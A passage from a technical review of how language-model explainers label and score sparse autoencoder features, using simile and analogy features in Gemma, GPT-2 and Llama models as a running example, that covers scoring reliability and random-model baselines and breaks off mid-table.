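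In the last step, the explainer model reduces everything to one sentence. Its prompt includes an instruction not to list possible interpretations and lets it leave out uninformative examples. A feature that responds to both similes and lists of ingredients would therefore probably get a label that covers only one of them or is vague enough to cover both. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free sentences with a structured description language, which produced descriptions that were as accurate as ordinary labels and more consistent. A suitable structure could require the explainer to specify whether "comparisons" means a set of words or a meaning, which a free sentence can leave unclear.

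### The same method with three explainers

Labels are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the explainer, according to a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Feature 12558, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B, is a good example because Neuronpedia has three labels for it from the same method:

| Explainer | Label (some shortened) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | emotional and dramatic imagery related to physical sensations and experiences |
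| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | similes comparing actions or states to extreme or vivid imagery |
| GPT-5 | idiomatic, hyperbolic comparisons, especially similes and set phrases |

The method is Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which keeps the default OpenAI prompts and the list of tokens with activations but lets users choose newer explainers. The three models therefore had the same instructions and presumably much the same passages, so their labels differ mostly because of the explainer. A bot requested the GPT-4o mini label, and a user later requested the other two. Until the user did so, someone searching for "simile" could have missed the feature.

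All three labels could describe "her heart pounded like a drum". GPT-4o mini's label covers the vividness and the bodily sensation, while the other two cover the comparison. A few other sentences would separate them:

- "Her heart pounded and her throat closed" has the sensation without a comparison.
- "The atom is like the solar system" has a comparison without the sensation or the exaggeration.
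- "I've told you a million times" has the exaggeration without a comparison.

A comparison feature should be active on the atom sentence. Even the two labels that mention similes give little reason to expect this of feature 12558, because both specify vivid or exaggerated language. If they are right, the feature responds to a figure of speech rather than to comparison in general.

The promoted tokens don't help, since they include "RegressionTest", "FunctionFlags" and "Landscaping". The density is more useful. At 0.413%, the feature is active on about 13,000 of the 3.1 million tokens in Neuronpedia's sample. If a typical simile kept it active for five tokens, there would have to be a simile about every 1,200 tokens to account for all of this activity. That seems like a lot for the sample, which comes from the Pile and so includes plenty of code and scientific papers. The feature is probably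 also active on other text, at least weakly, and GPT-4o mini's label may be partly right about that text.

The newer explainers' labels seem to capture something that the older explainer's label left out. But their agreement is only limited support for this, because both explainers were probably given the same passages, and any simile with "like" in those passages would have skewed both labels.

### Adding promoted tokens and steered text

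An explainer can also label a feature from its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this. VocabProj gives the explainer the 50 tokens the feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. TokenChange sets the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most on average.

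Labels based on activating passages were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, while labels based on output tokens were usually better at predicting what the model writes when the feature's activation is raised. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally worked best. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words to do with war. The two facts together suggested a feature for "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have revealed alone.

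Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 features whose labels had passed both input and output tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different but compatible aspects of the feature, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13% had no clear relation between their labels.

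An explainer that sees only the tokens a feature promotes could miss the feature's role in a comparison. GPT-2's feature for "like a..." phrases promotes "sponge", "snail" and "predator", and from those tokens alone an explainer might well write "animals and household objects". If it also saw the activating passages, it could write "predicts the second half of a simile after 'like a'". TokenChange could also have trouble with comparison features, because random passages contain few unfinished comparisons, so raising such a feature in them might have little effect on any particular word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that both methods can describe only what vocabulary tokens can express.

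The tokens a feature promotes can still help the explainer label it when the passages that activate it don't. EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation, in which the explainer found no pattern, but the tokens it promoted were "her", "she", "herself" and other feminine pronouns. A late-layer feature that prepares the model to write "similarly" or "by analogy" could also activate on passages with no obvious pattern.

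A feature's output tokens can also help when no known passages activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from their output tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were just the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. Such a prompt shows only that the feature responds to that token, so it would not be evidence that a "metaphor" feature activated this way responds to metaphors.

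Several Neuronpedia methods combine passages with promoted tokens. *np_token-act-pair-logits* adds promoted tokens to the OpenAI format and calls for shorter labels without openings such as "phrases related to". *np_max-act-logits*, an imitation of the method Anthropic used for its circuit charts, gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak of activation, the peak token and the ten most promoted tokens. Its labels are often a word or two. For one feature in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The example passage on the page is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so Gemini apparently described the word fragment and GPT-4.1 nano the subject of the text. Given a simile, an explainer could similarly label the feature as the word "like" or as figurative writing.

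Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* gives the explainer the same evidence but fewer instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the explainer, it labelled feature 110979, in layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B, "by analogy with". For the same feature, OpenAI's o4-mini used the older token-and-activation method and wrote a label about abstract relational or connective terms, such as "analogy", "association", "correlative" and "accordingly". Both the method and the explainer changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

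The feature's density is evidence against the narrower label. A density of 0.086% implies about 2,700 active tokens in Neuronpedia's sample. Even if the phrase "by analogy with" occurred once in every 100,000 tokens, which is probably a high estimate, it would appear about 31 times and account for fewer than 100 of those active tokens. The explainer may have copied the phrase from the top passages. The broader label could cover more of the other 2,600, but it is no better as evidence of a comparison feature, because "accordingly" introduces a consequence and two things can be associated without being alike. Neither label implies that the feature would be active on "Juliet is the sun", and the promoted tokens, which include the Chinese for "we" and the French for "certain", are inconclusive.

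### A label with its working attached

There is normally no record of how an explainer used the evidence. Feature 118197 in layer 30 of Gemma-4-31B, the best candidate in the earlier search, is an exception because Neuronpedia saved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's entire answer as the label. The answer first concludes that the feature represents similarity or comparison, then cites the promoted tokens as strong support. It discusses the passages after that, when it already has an interpretation to fit them to.

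The explainer then lists ten pairs, each made of a highly active token and the token after it. It marks two of them, "FA DCS" and "yet I", as having no clear pattern, and five more, such as "their the" and "it the", as "general". Only "similar to", "this relate" and "structurally distinct" remain as support. Setting aside the general pairs is reasonable enough, since "the" can follow almost anything. But the short final answer, "Detecting similarity and comparison", does not show that seven of the ten pairs were set aside.

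The explainer also counted examples as support that it could have counted against its interpretation. It accepted "structurally distinct" because noticing a difference implies a comparison. If both likeness and difference count as support, almost any pair of things would qualify. The explainer's reasoning mentions "likeness and difference" just before the end, but its final answer leaves out difference. Another passage contains "compare our THFA DCS". The explainer cited the word "compare", although activation peaked on "FA", part of what looks like an abbreviation. The feature may have been responding to the comparison that "compare" had set up or to something else about the abbreviation, but the explainer did not address the second possibility.

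The same explainer treated the evidence differently for a feature of a Gemma 3 transcoder, for which Neuronpedia also saved the explainer's reasoning. The promoted tokens came from a mixture of scripts, so the explainer set them aside as possibly misleading and used the passages instead. The active tokens included "Lookout", "something", "locked" and "time". After many attempts, it settled on the label "specific word plus expected next element", which would fit nearly any text. Its reasoning repeats the prompt's rules, which require 3 to 20 words, a specific pattern and no phrases such as "words related to". These rules push explainers towards a short, specific pattern whether or not the feature has one. In the saved reasoning for a feature about famous titles, the explainer counts the words in its candidate labels to check that they fit the limit.

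Feldhus and Kopf point out that explanations written by language models are often plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful, so a written explanation may not reflect how the explainer reached its answer. The saved working still shows which examples the explainer did not explain well, and a tester could start with "FA" and "yet".

### Labels from the model's weights

Liu and Deng examine a feature without using the passages or the explainer. They read the tokens it promotes from its decoder direction, and they compare its encoder direction with the model's embedding of each input token. The tokens that align best with the encoder direction are the most likely to activate the feature on their own. For a feature that detects the word "like", these should include "like", "Like" and perhaps their equivalents in other languages. Such a list would be direct evidence of a comparison-word feature,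 free of bias from any sample of text.

A comparison feature would be much harder to recognise from a list of single tokens, because the list leaves out context. "Sun" is metaphorical in "Juliet is the sun" and literal in "the planet orbits the sun", but the token is the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none of the encoder lists are coherent after the first third of the model, which also makes such a feature hard to recognise.

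Liu and Deng count a feature's list of promoted tokens as coherent if the tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if the feature's scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Their thresholds come from the median feature in one calibration layer, so the share of features that pass depends partly on that choice. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, about a quarter of features had coherent lists. The "like a..." feature would probably fail, since "sponge" and "snail" are spelled differently from "predator". This would mean only that its output does not centre on one small group of words.

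A feature may affect attention in ways that aren't apparent from the passages where it is active or the tokens it promotes. When a feature adds its direction to a token's vector, it can change which tokens the next attention layer attends to from that position, or how strongly later tokens attend to it. Researchers can calculate both effects from the model's weights. In "Paris is to France as Berlin is to", for example, a feature might help the final "to" attend to "France" without promoting any word. The calculation could show that the feature affects attention, but a researcher would still have to work out whether the effect is related to analogy.

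### Testing and revising a label

The methods described so far write each label once. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples, was shown how the neuron responded to them and revised its label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) extends this into a loop in which an agent proposes competing hypotheses, writes prompts to distinguish them, measures the feature's activation and revises the hypotheses. On Gemma 2 models, the agent's labels were better than those written in one step.

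According to Liu and Deng, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), by Ma and colleagues, similarly found that one-step labels are often superficial and oversimplified.

Revision suits comparison features well because top passages can't show whether a feature responds to comparison itself or to something that often accompanies it, such as vivid description, which is the hardest thing to determine about these features. If an explainer first labelled feature 12558 "similes", an agent could propose "vivid physical description" instead and test "her heart pounded and her throat closed", which contains no simile. If the feature were strongly active, "similes" would be too narrow. The agent could then test a dull comparison, such as "this form is like the old one", to find out whether vividness was necessary.

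The label still depends on which competing hypotheses the agent considers. If its hypotheses are "similes" and "vivid description", and every simile it writes contains "like", it may never discover that the feature activates only when that word is present. Revising a label also can't make the feature itself more coherent. After enough exceptions, the accurate label for a supposed comparison feature might be a list of unrelated uses, which won't fit a format that requires one short sentence.

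### Natural language autoencoders

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is one of two recent methods that train a model to put internal activity into words directly. It inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tunes the model's later layers to write the label. The fine-tuned model can then label features it has not seen, including features from separately trained SAEs. A model trained this way is likely to reproduce biases in its training labels. If "like" features tended to be labelled as simile features in the training data, the model might label new ones the same way.

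A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not learn from feature labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives the vector h from one layer at one token and writes a text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes this error small on average:

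L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output vector. An NLA compresses the input vector into a few paragraphs of English instead of the few active features an SAE uses. The trained NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the input vectors.

The error does not measure whether the text is true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the passage up to the token in question, so that the text would be readable from the start. The finished NLAs still produce false details. For example, the text for a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

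An NLA could help where SAEs have failed. If no feature is active on "Juliet is the sun", a researcher could check whether the NLA's description of the model's vector at "sun" mentions a comparison. But the line is famous, and the description might mention metaphor only because the line is recognisably Shakespeare's. A plain, unfamiliar metaphor would be a better test. Even then, the description would apply to the whole vector and would not identify a comparison feature.

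Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer a single SAE feature's direction instead of an ordinary vector. Some of the labels were reasonable and matched the feature's top passages. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and say they don't know why it sometimes works. A single direction may be unlike anything in the verbalizer's training data, which consisted of whole vectors that normally combine many features. The verbalizer also receives nothing from the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, so its label can't show whether a comparison feature needs a cue word to activate.

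In May 2026, Neuronpedia offered NLAs for two models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. These NLAs could not label the simile and analogy features examined here, because the features come from other models (GPT-2, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4).

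## Scoring a label, and how stable the scores are

Researchers usually test a label by giving it to a second language model, the scorer, and asking it to predict where in some new text the feature should be active. If "similes" is the right label, the scorer should be able to pick out the passages that activate the feature. There are several ways to turn its answers into a score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them and found that a feature's score often depends more on the passages in the test than on the feature.

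### Four ways to compute a score

Simulation is the oldest of the four. Bills and colleagues introduced it in 2023 along with their neuron labels. The scorer reads the label and a passage, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations p and the actual activations a:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0. Suppose a feature's activations on "moves like a snail" are 0, 8, 5 and 1. Given the label "the word 'like'", a scorer might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.81. Given the label "similes", it might predict 2, 8, 6 and 8, because "snail" is as much a part of the simile as "like" is, and the correlation falls to 0.57. Simulation can therefore score a label about a cue word higher even when the feature needs a whole comparison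 to activate, because its activation peaks on the cue.

Detection is an easier task, in which the scorer reads whole passages and answers yes or no for each. EleutherAI's 2024 version tested each feature on 50 activating passages, spread evenly over the feature's activation range, and 20 random passages on which it was inactive. The score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. Some researchers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the scorer ranks an active passage above an inactive one. The two measures are equal for yes-or-no answers if ties count as half.

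Fuzzing tests whether the label fits particular tokens. The scorer reads activating passages with some tokens marked by double angle brackets, and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. EleutherAI marked the right tokens in 50 passages and randomly chosen wrong ones in 20. The scorer generally accepted the correct marks but was very bad at spotting the wrong ones, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

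Van der Ben and colleagues took their purity measure from a framework called FADE. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the label: 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. Researchers drop the passages rated 1, rank the rest by the feature's activation and calculate the average precision. If the passages ranked first and third express the concept and the second does not, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, which averages to a score of 0.83. A random ranking scores about the share of passages that express the concept. For a label about similes, a purity of 0.5 could therefore be excellent if few passages in the sample contain one, but no better than chance if half of them do.

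Researchers have moved away from simulation because of its cost. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing. The average of its detection and fuzzing scores correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores, so the cheaper methods are only a partial substitute. Researchers still use detection with small test sets. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), for example, uses ten active and ten silent passages per neuron.

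A label can score low because the feature is incoherent, because the explainer described a coherent feature badly, or because the scorer misapplied a good label. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that label scores make it hard to separate the quality of the features from how well they were explained and scored. EleutherAI had already found that smaller scorers give lower scores to the same labels.

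### Why easy negatives flatter a label

High scores can also mislead, mainly because most text is unrelated to any given feature. Take a feature labelled "comparisons" that is active on 0.194% of passages. Suppose a scorer using this label accepts 90% of the passages that activate the feature and wrongly accepts 2% of the rest. The scorer's balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 98%, or 94%.

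In 100,000 passages, however, 194 activate the feature and 99,806 do not. The scorer accepts about 175 of the active passages and 1,996 of the inactive ones. Only about 8% of the passages it picks out activate the feature. This share is the label's precision:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of passages that activate the feature, t is the share of active passages the scorer accepts, and f is the share of inactive passages it accepts. Balanced accuracy gives the active and inactive groups equal weight, although inactive passages are about 500 times as common here. For precision to reach 50%, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.175%.

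A typical test is much too small to distinguish a label that wrongly accepts 2% of random negatives (passages on which the feature is inactive) from one that wrongly accepts 0.175%. With ten random negatives, the label with the 2% error rate has an 82% chance of making no mistakes. A tester would need about 1,700 negatives without an error to be reasonably sure that a label's rate was below 0.175%.

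The wrongly accepted passages matter because they may be the ones that separate rival labels. If the feature really responds to similes with "like", the label "comparisons" will go wrong on metaphors and on similes with "as". A handful of random passages may contain none of these. To see the effect, suppose that the ten active passages in a test are all similes with "like", and that the scorer applies every label perfectly:

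| Negatives in the test | Score of "comparisons" | Score of "similes with 'like'" |
|---|---|---|
| ten passages without any comparison | 100% | 100% |
| five of those and five metaphors such as "Juliet is the sun" | 75% | 100% |
| ten metaphors | 50% | 100% |

The feature and both labels are the same in every row, yet the score for "comparisons" drops from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Metaphors are near-miss negatives for this feature because they have all but one part of what it responds to. Sentences such as "I like tea" are another kind of near miss, and would lower the score of a third label, "the word 'like'". Like the 100% in the first row, the 50% in the last isn't the label's true accuracy, since ordinary text isn't made up of metaphors. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the negatives used.

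EleutherAI made a similar criticism of its own scores, using the example of a feature for the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would cover all the activating text, and random negatives would be a weak test of whether it was too broad. EleutherAI tried to get harder negatives from features with similar decoder directions. For a simile feature, these neighbours might include features for "as" or "similarly". The method did not fully account for neighbouring features that are active on the same passage, so EleutherAI left the results in an appendix. It also asked a model to write ten new passages to fit each label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the passages did not activate the feature.

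Some test sets have very few negatives. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a scoring set, based on the SAEBench evaluation suite, with 12 passages chosen by activation and only 2 random ones. If that description is right and the score is plain accuracy, a label vague enough to fit any text would score 12 out of 14, or 86%.

Reporting precision separately helps, but precision also depends on the mix of active and inactive passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 for its labels and a recall (the share of active examples accepted) of 0.64. If the tests had equal numbers of active and inactive examples, the scorer wrongly accepted about 11% of the inactive ones. The paper's features are active on more than a tenth of the tokens in a language, so these errors may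 lower their precision only modestly in ordinary text. For a feature active on 0.194% of passages, the same rates would give a precision of about 1%.

Easy positive examples can also inflate a label's score. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores from a mixture of top and random text fragments with scores from random fragments alone. The random-only scores were significantly lower, although SAE features still did better than the baselines. A label written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly can miss weaker activations, such as a simile feature's response to "I like tea", and a test built only from those passages can miss them too.

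*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes sanity checks for scoring methods, including tests with missing labels, extra labels and unbalanced concepts. A tester could apply this idea to comparison features by scoring a deliberately broad label, such as "figurative or descriptive writing". If the broad label scores as well as "similes", the test has not shown that the feature is about similes.

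### Repeating the test on the same features

Even a well-designed test is of little use for choosing features if the result changes each time someone runs it. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this on SAEs for two models: Pythia-160M, a small model from EleutherAI, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and used passages of 32 tokens. Google's Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time:

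- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest, with a new label each time
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- **Paraphrase:** the original label or one of three rewordings

To measure stability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

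The between-feature variance measures how much features differ from one another, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes when the test is repeated. If three features score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in every repetition, the ICC is 1. If the two variances are equal, the ICC is 0.5. At 0, a feature's score in one test doesn't help predict its score in the next. Estimates slightly below 0 mean much the same thing. Van der Ben and colleagues count values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good.

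Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

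Detection scores were fairly stable when the explainer changed (0.747 and 0.846) but very unstable when new passages were drawn (0.178 and 0.071), so the passages mattered much more than the model that wrote the label. Labels with different meanings can have similar detection scores, especially when the negatives are random. One explainer labelled feature 12558 as emotional imagery and two others labelled it as similes, but most random passages contain neither, so a scorer could reject them correctly with either label.

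Fuzzing was unreliable in every row, even when only the wording of the label changed. The paraphrase results for the other scores may be slightly inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC on Pythia was still 0.868 for detection and 0.797 for simulation, but fell from 0.650 to 0.459 for purity.

A low ICC across corpora is partly expected, since a simile feature, for example, might be easier to recognise in fiction than in code. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, so specialised features can't be the whole explanation. A feature's label can also change while its score stays stable. One Pythia feature was labelled "diseases, infections, and medical conditions" on Wikipedia, with a simulation score of 0.694, but got a label about computer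 viruses on code, with a score of 0.793.

Feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE received nearly the same label on all five draws, always about algebraic equations or expressions, but its simulation score was 0.729 on one draw and −0.177 on another. Since the label hardly changed, the difference probably comes from the test passages. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a score is stable by checking whether the labels agree.

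### Why the average looks stable

On Pythia, the average detection score was between 0.611 and 0.629 in all five draws. Individual features' scores can vary much more than this, because rises and falls cancel out in the average. If one feature's score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and another's falls from 0.7 to 0.5, their average stays at 0.6. Researchers can use the average to estimate roughly how well labels work for a whole SAE, but not to judge whether the label "similes" works for a particular feature.

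Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw with the top ten on another. Their figures imply that the two lists shared fewer than one feature on average, on either model. Between paraphrases, about nine of the ten were the same. Someone who picked the ten best-labelled features for further study would therefore get an almost entirely different set after a new draw.

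The small size of the test explains part of this. With ten active and ten inactive passages, each answer changes the detection score by 0.05. The standard deviation of the scores across features was only about 0.05, so a typical difference between two features was one or two answers. Many features must have had tied scores, which could explain why the top ten on Pythia also changed almost completely between explainers, despite the ICC of 0.747. If a scorer is right on 80% of active passages and 80% of inactive ones, the typical sampling error is about nine percentage points with ten passages of each kind, and about three with a hundred of each.

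Average scores varied widely between the five draws on Pythia, although Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that they are stable under most conditions. The average simulation score ranged from −0.124 to 0.522, and average purity from 0.302 to 0.623. Random differences between passages should nearly cancel out over the experiment's 239 features. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, with similar averages, so something about each draw must have affected most features in the same way. Perhaps a shared random seed selected passages of the same rank for every feature. The experiment's set-up may therefore explain some of the instability under new draws, but it can't explain all of it. A shift that affected every feature equally would leave the rankings unchanged, whereas the top ten for simulation overlapped no more than chance would predict.

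The simulation results also need caution because the paper defines simulation token by token, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per passage. If the experiments used that prompt, each correlation came from a small set of passages and would be much noisier than one calculated over hundreds of tokens.

Van der Ben and colleagues originally wanted to find out whether scores can show that one SAE design is better than another. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each part of the procedure and how much from the design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variation and the design for 2% according to the table, but 59% and less than 7% according to the text. For detection on Apertus, the corpus accounts for 46% and the design for 15% according to the table. The exact shares are uncertain, but the procedure accounts for more variation than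 the design in every case. Chanin (2026) reached a related conclusion about SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of the benchmark's metrics failed several checks and should not be used, and the others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

All of this concerns reliability, or whether repeated tests agree. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test validity, or whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, if every negative is a random passage without a comparison, the label "comparisons" could get the same high score for a "like" feature in every repetition and still be wrong. An unreliable score is worse for anyone studying a single feature, because a score that changes completely from one draw to the next can't be a valid measure of that feature.

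The proposed remedy is to repeat the test with several draws and report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), along with the corpus, the sampling method and the explainer. An ICC needs many features, so it doesn't directly apply to a study of one comparison feature. A researcher could instead score that feature's label on several sets of passages and report the range. The results so far come from one scorer and one layer of each model, so a stronger scorer might do better.

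### Scores for models that have learned nothing

Even a consistent score of 0.85 is hard to judge without knowing what a label would score if the feature reflected nothing the model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting models and labelled 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

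In a further control, every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores were close to chance. This suggests that the random models scored high because they start from the same vector each time a given token appears, and their layers transform that vector consistently. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the word "like", and an explainer can label it correctly, even though the model has learned nothing about similes.

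Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ q_t log q_t

Here q_t is the share of the feature's total activation in its top passages that falls on token t. A feature active only on "like" has an entropy H of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a feature equally active on "like", "as", "similar" and "resembles" has an entropy of 2. Entropy was generally low in all layers of the random models but increased in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features there depended less on individual words.

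A comparison feature should have high entropy, because comparisons such as "Juliet is the sun" and "moves like a snail" have almost no words in common. But features in the control also had high entropy, since they responded to no word in particular, and their labels predicted almost nothing. A comparison feature would therefore also need a label that predicts its activation well.

Defenders of SAEs responded in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion thread. One commenter argued that the scores were similar because SAEs on random models still have single-token features, which are the easiest kind to label. All three random-model features sampled in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Others pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model. The random version had many single-token features, but Bricken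 and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for the rest. Another commenter would "strongly bet" that features from random models are much worse in quality.

The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have learned something from trained models. The defenders accept that the score rewards simple features, and their argument depends on this. This matters for comparison features because a feature for "like" is a single-token feature, which a random model can supply. A good score for "similes using the word 'like'" would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned anything about similes.

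Label scores can still detect large differences. *Sparse Transformer* reports a score of 0.866 for neurons in a model designed so that few neurons are active at once, and 0.605 for neurons in a conventional model with the same validation loss. Chance was 0.5. The scores therefore partly reflect how easy units are to describe, even if they can't establish what the model has learned.

### Partly random autoencoders

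Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They began with artificial data containing 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and almost none of the rare ones. If language models behave similarly, an SAE could have well-labelled features for common words and none for a rarer property such as analogy.

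The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with three kinds of partly random SAE:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that features add to the rebuilt vector stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** those directions can move, but only within about 37 degrees of where they started.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when features activate stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

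Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label 200 features from each SAE, and had another copy of the model test each label on 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. The average score was 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.88 for one with a soft-frozen decoder. They conclude that a high score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

That conclusion holds for the decoder, but it is less surprising than it sounds because a label score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and the encoder in the soft-frozen SAE was still trained. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. "Match" is also a little strong for other measures. Across the frozen variants, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding a feature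 for a given concept, and in 20 of 30 on editing the model's answers. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

Even so, 30% is a lot for random encoder directions. A feature with an untrained encoder could easily score 0.75 for a label such as "comparisons". The problem gets worse when researchers search for a concept, because they pick the best of many thousands of features rather than a typical one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by choosing the feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment, from other text. In one setting, the best features classified new examples with an accuracy of 0.70 in the trained SAE and 0.65 in the one with a random encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The team suggests that with tens of thousands of features, some will fit a concept by chance.

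A fair baseline for a simile feature would be the best simile feature in an SAE of the same width with a random encoder. If both features scored equally well on the same near-miss negatives, the score would not be evidence that training had produced a feature for similes.

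## Selecting features with paired sentences: the case of similes

Searching by label and scoring a label both depend on a language model's description of a feature. Researchers can instead write pairs of sentences that differ in one phenomenon, such as a sentence with a simile and the same sentence without it, and run both through the model being studied. Features that are active mostly on the sentences with similes become candidates, whatever their labels.

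A simple way to rank the candidates is by the difference between two rates. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, did this for slang with 131,072 features of an SAE:

Δ_i = P(f_i > 0 | slang) − P(f_i > 0 | literal)

A feature that is active on 60% of slang uses and 10% of literal uses has a Δ of 0.5.

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of similes by this method. It covers 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese, from plural nouns to politeness, with about 50 sentence pairs for each. The features come from TopK SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with 128 features active per token. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (2025), covers only 18 phenomena but gives more detail about individual features.

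### Sufficiency, necessity and their combination

Jing and colleagues rank features by two probabilities taken from causal analysis. The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how often adding a simile switches the feature on. It is calculated from the pairs in which the feature is off without the simile, as the share in which it is on with the simile. The probability of necessity (PN) measures how often removing the simile switches the feature off. It is calculated from the pairs in which the feature is on with the simile, as the share in which it is off without it. The harmonic mean of the two is the feature representation confidence (FRC):

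FRC = 2 · PS · PN / (PS + PN)

Suppose a feature behaves as follows on 50 pairs:

| | Off without the simile | On without the simile |
|---|---|---|
| On with the simile | 30 | 10 |
| Off with the simile | 5 | 5 |

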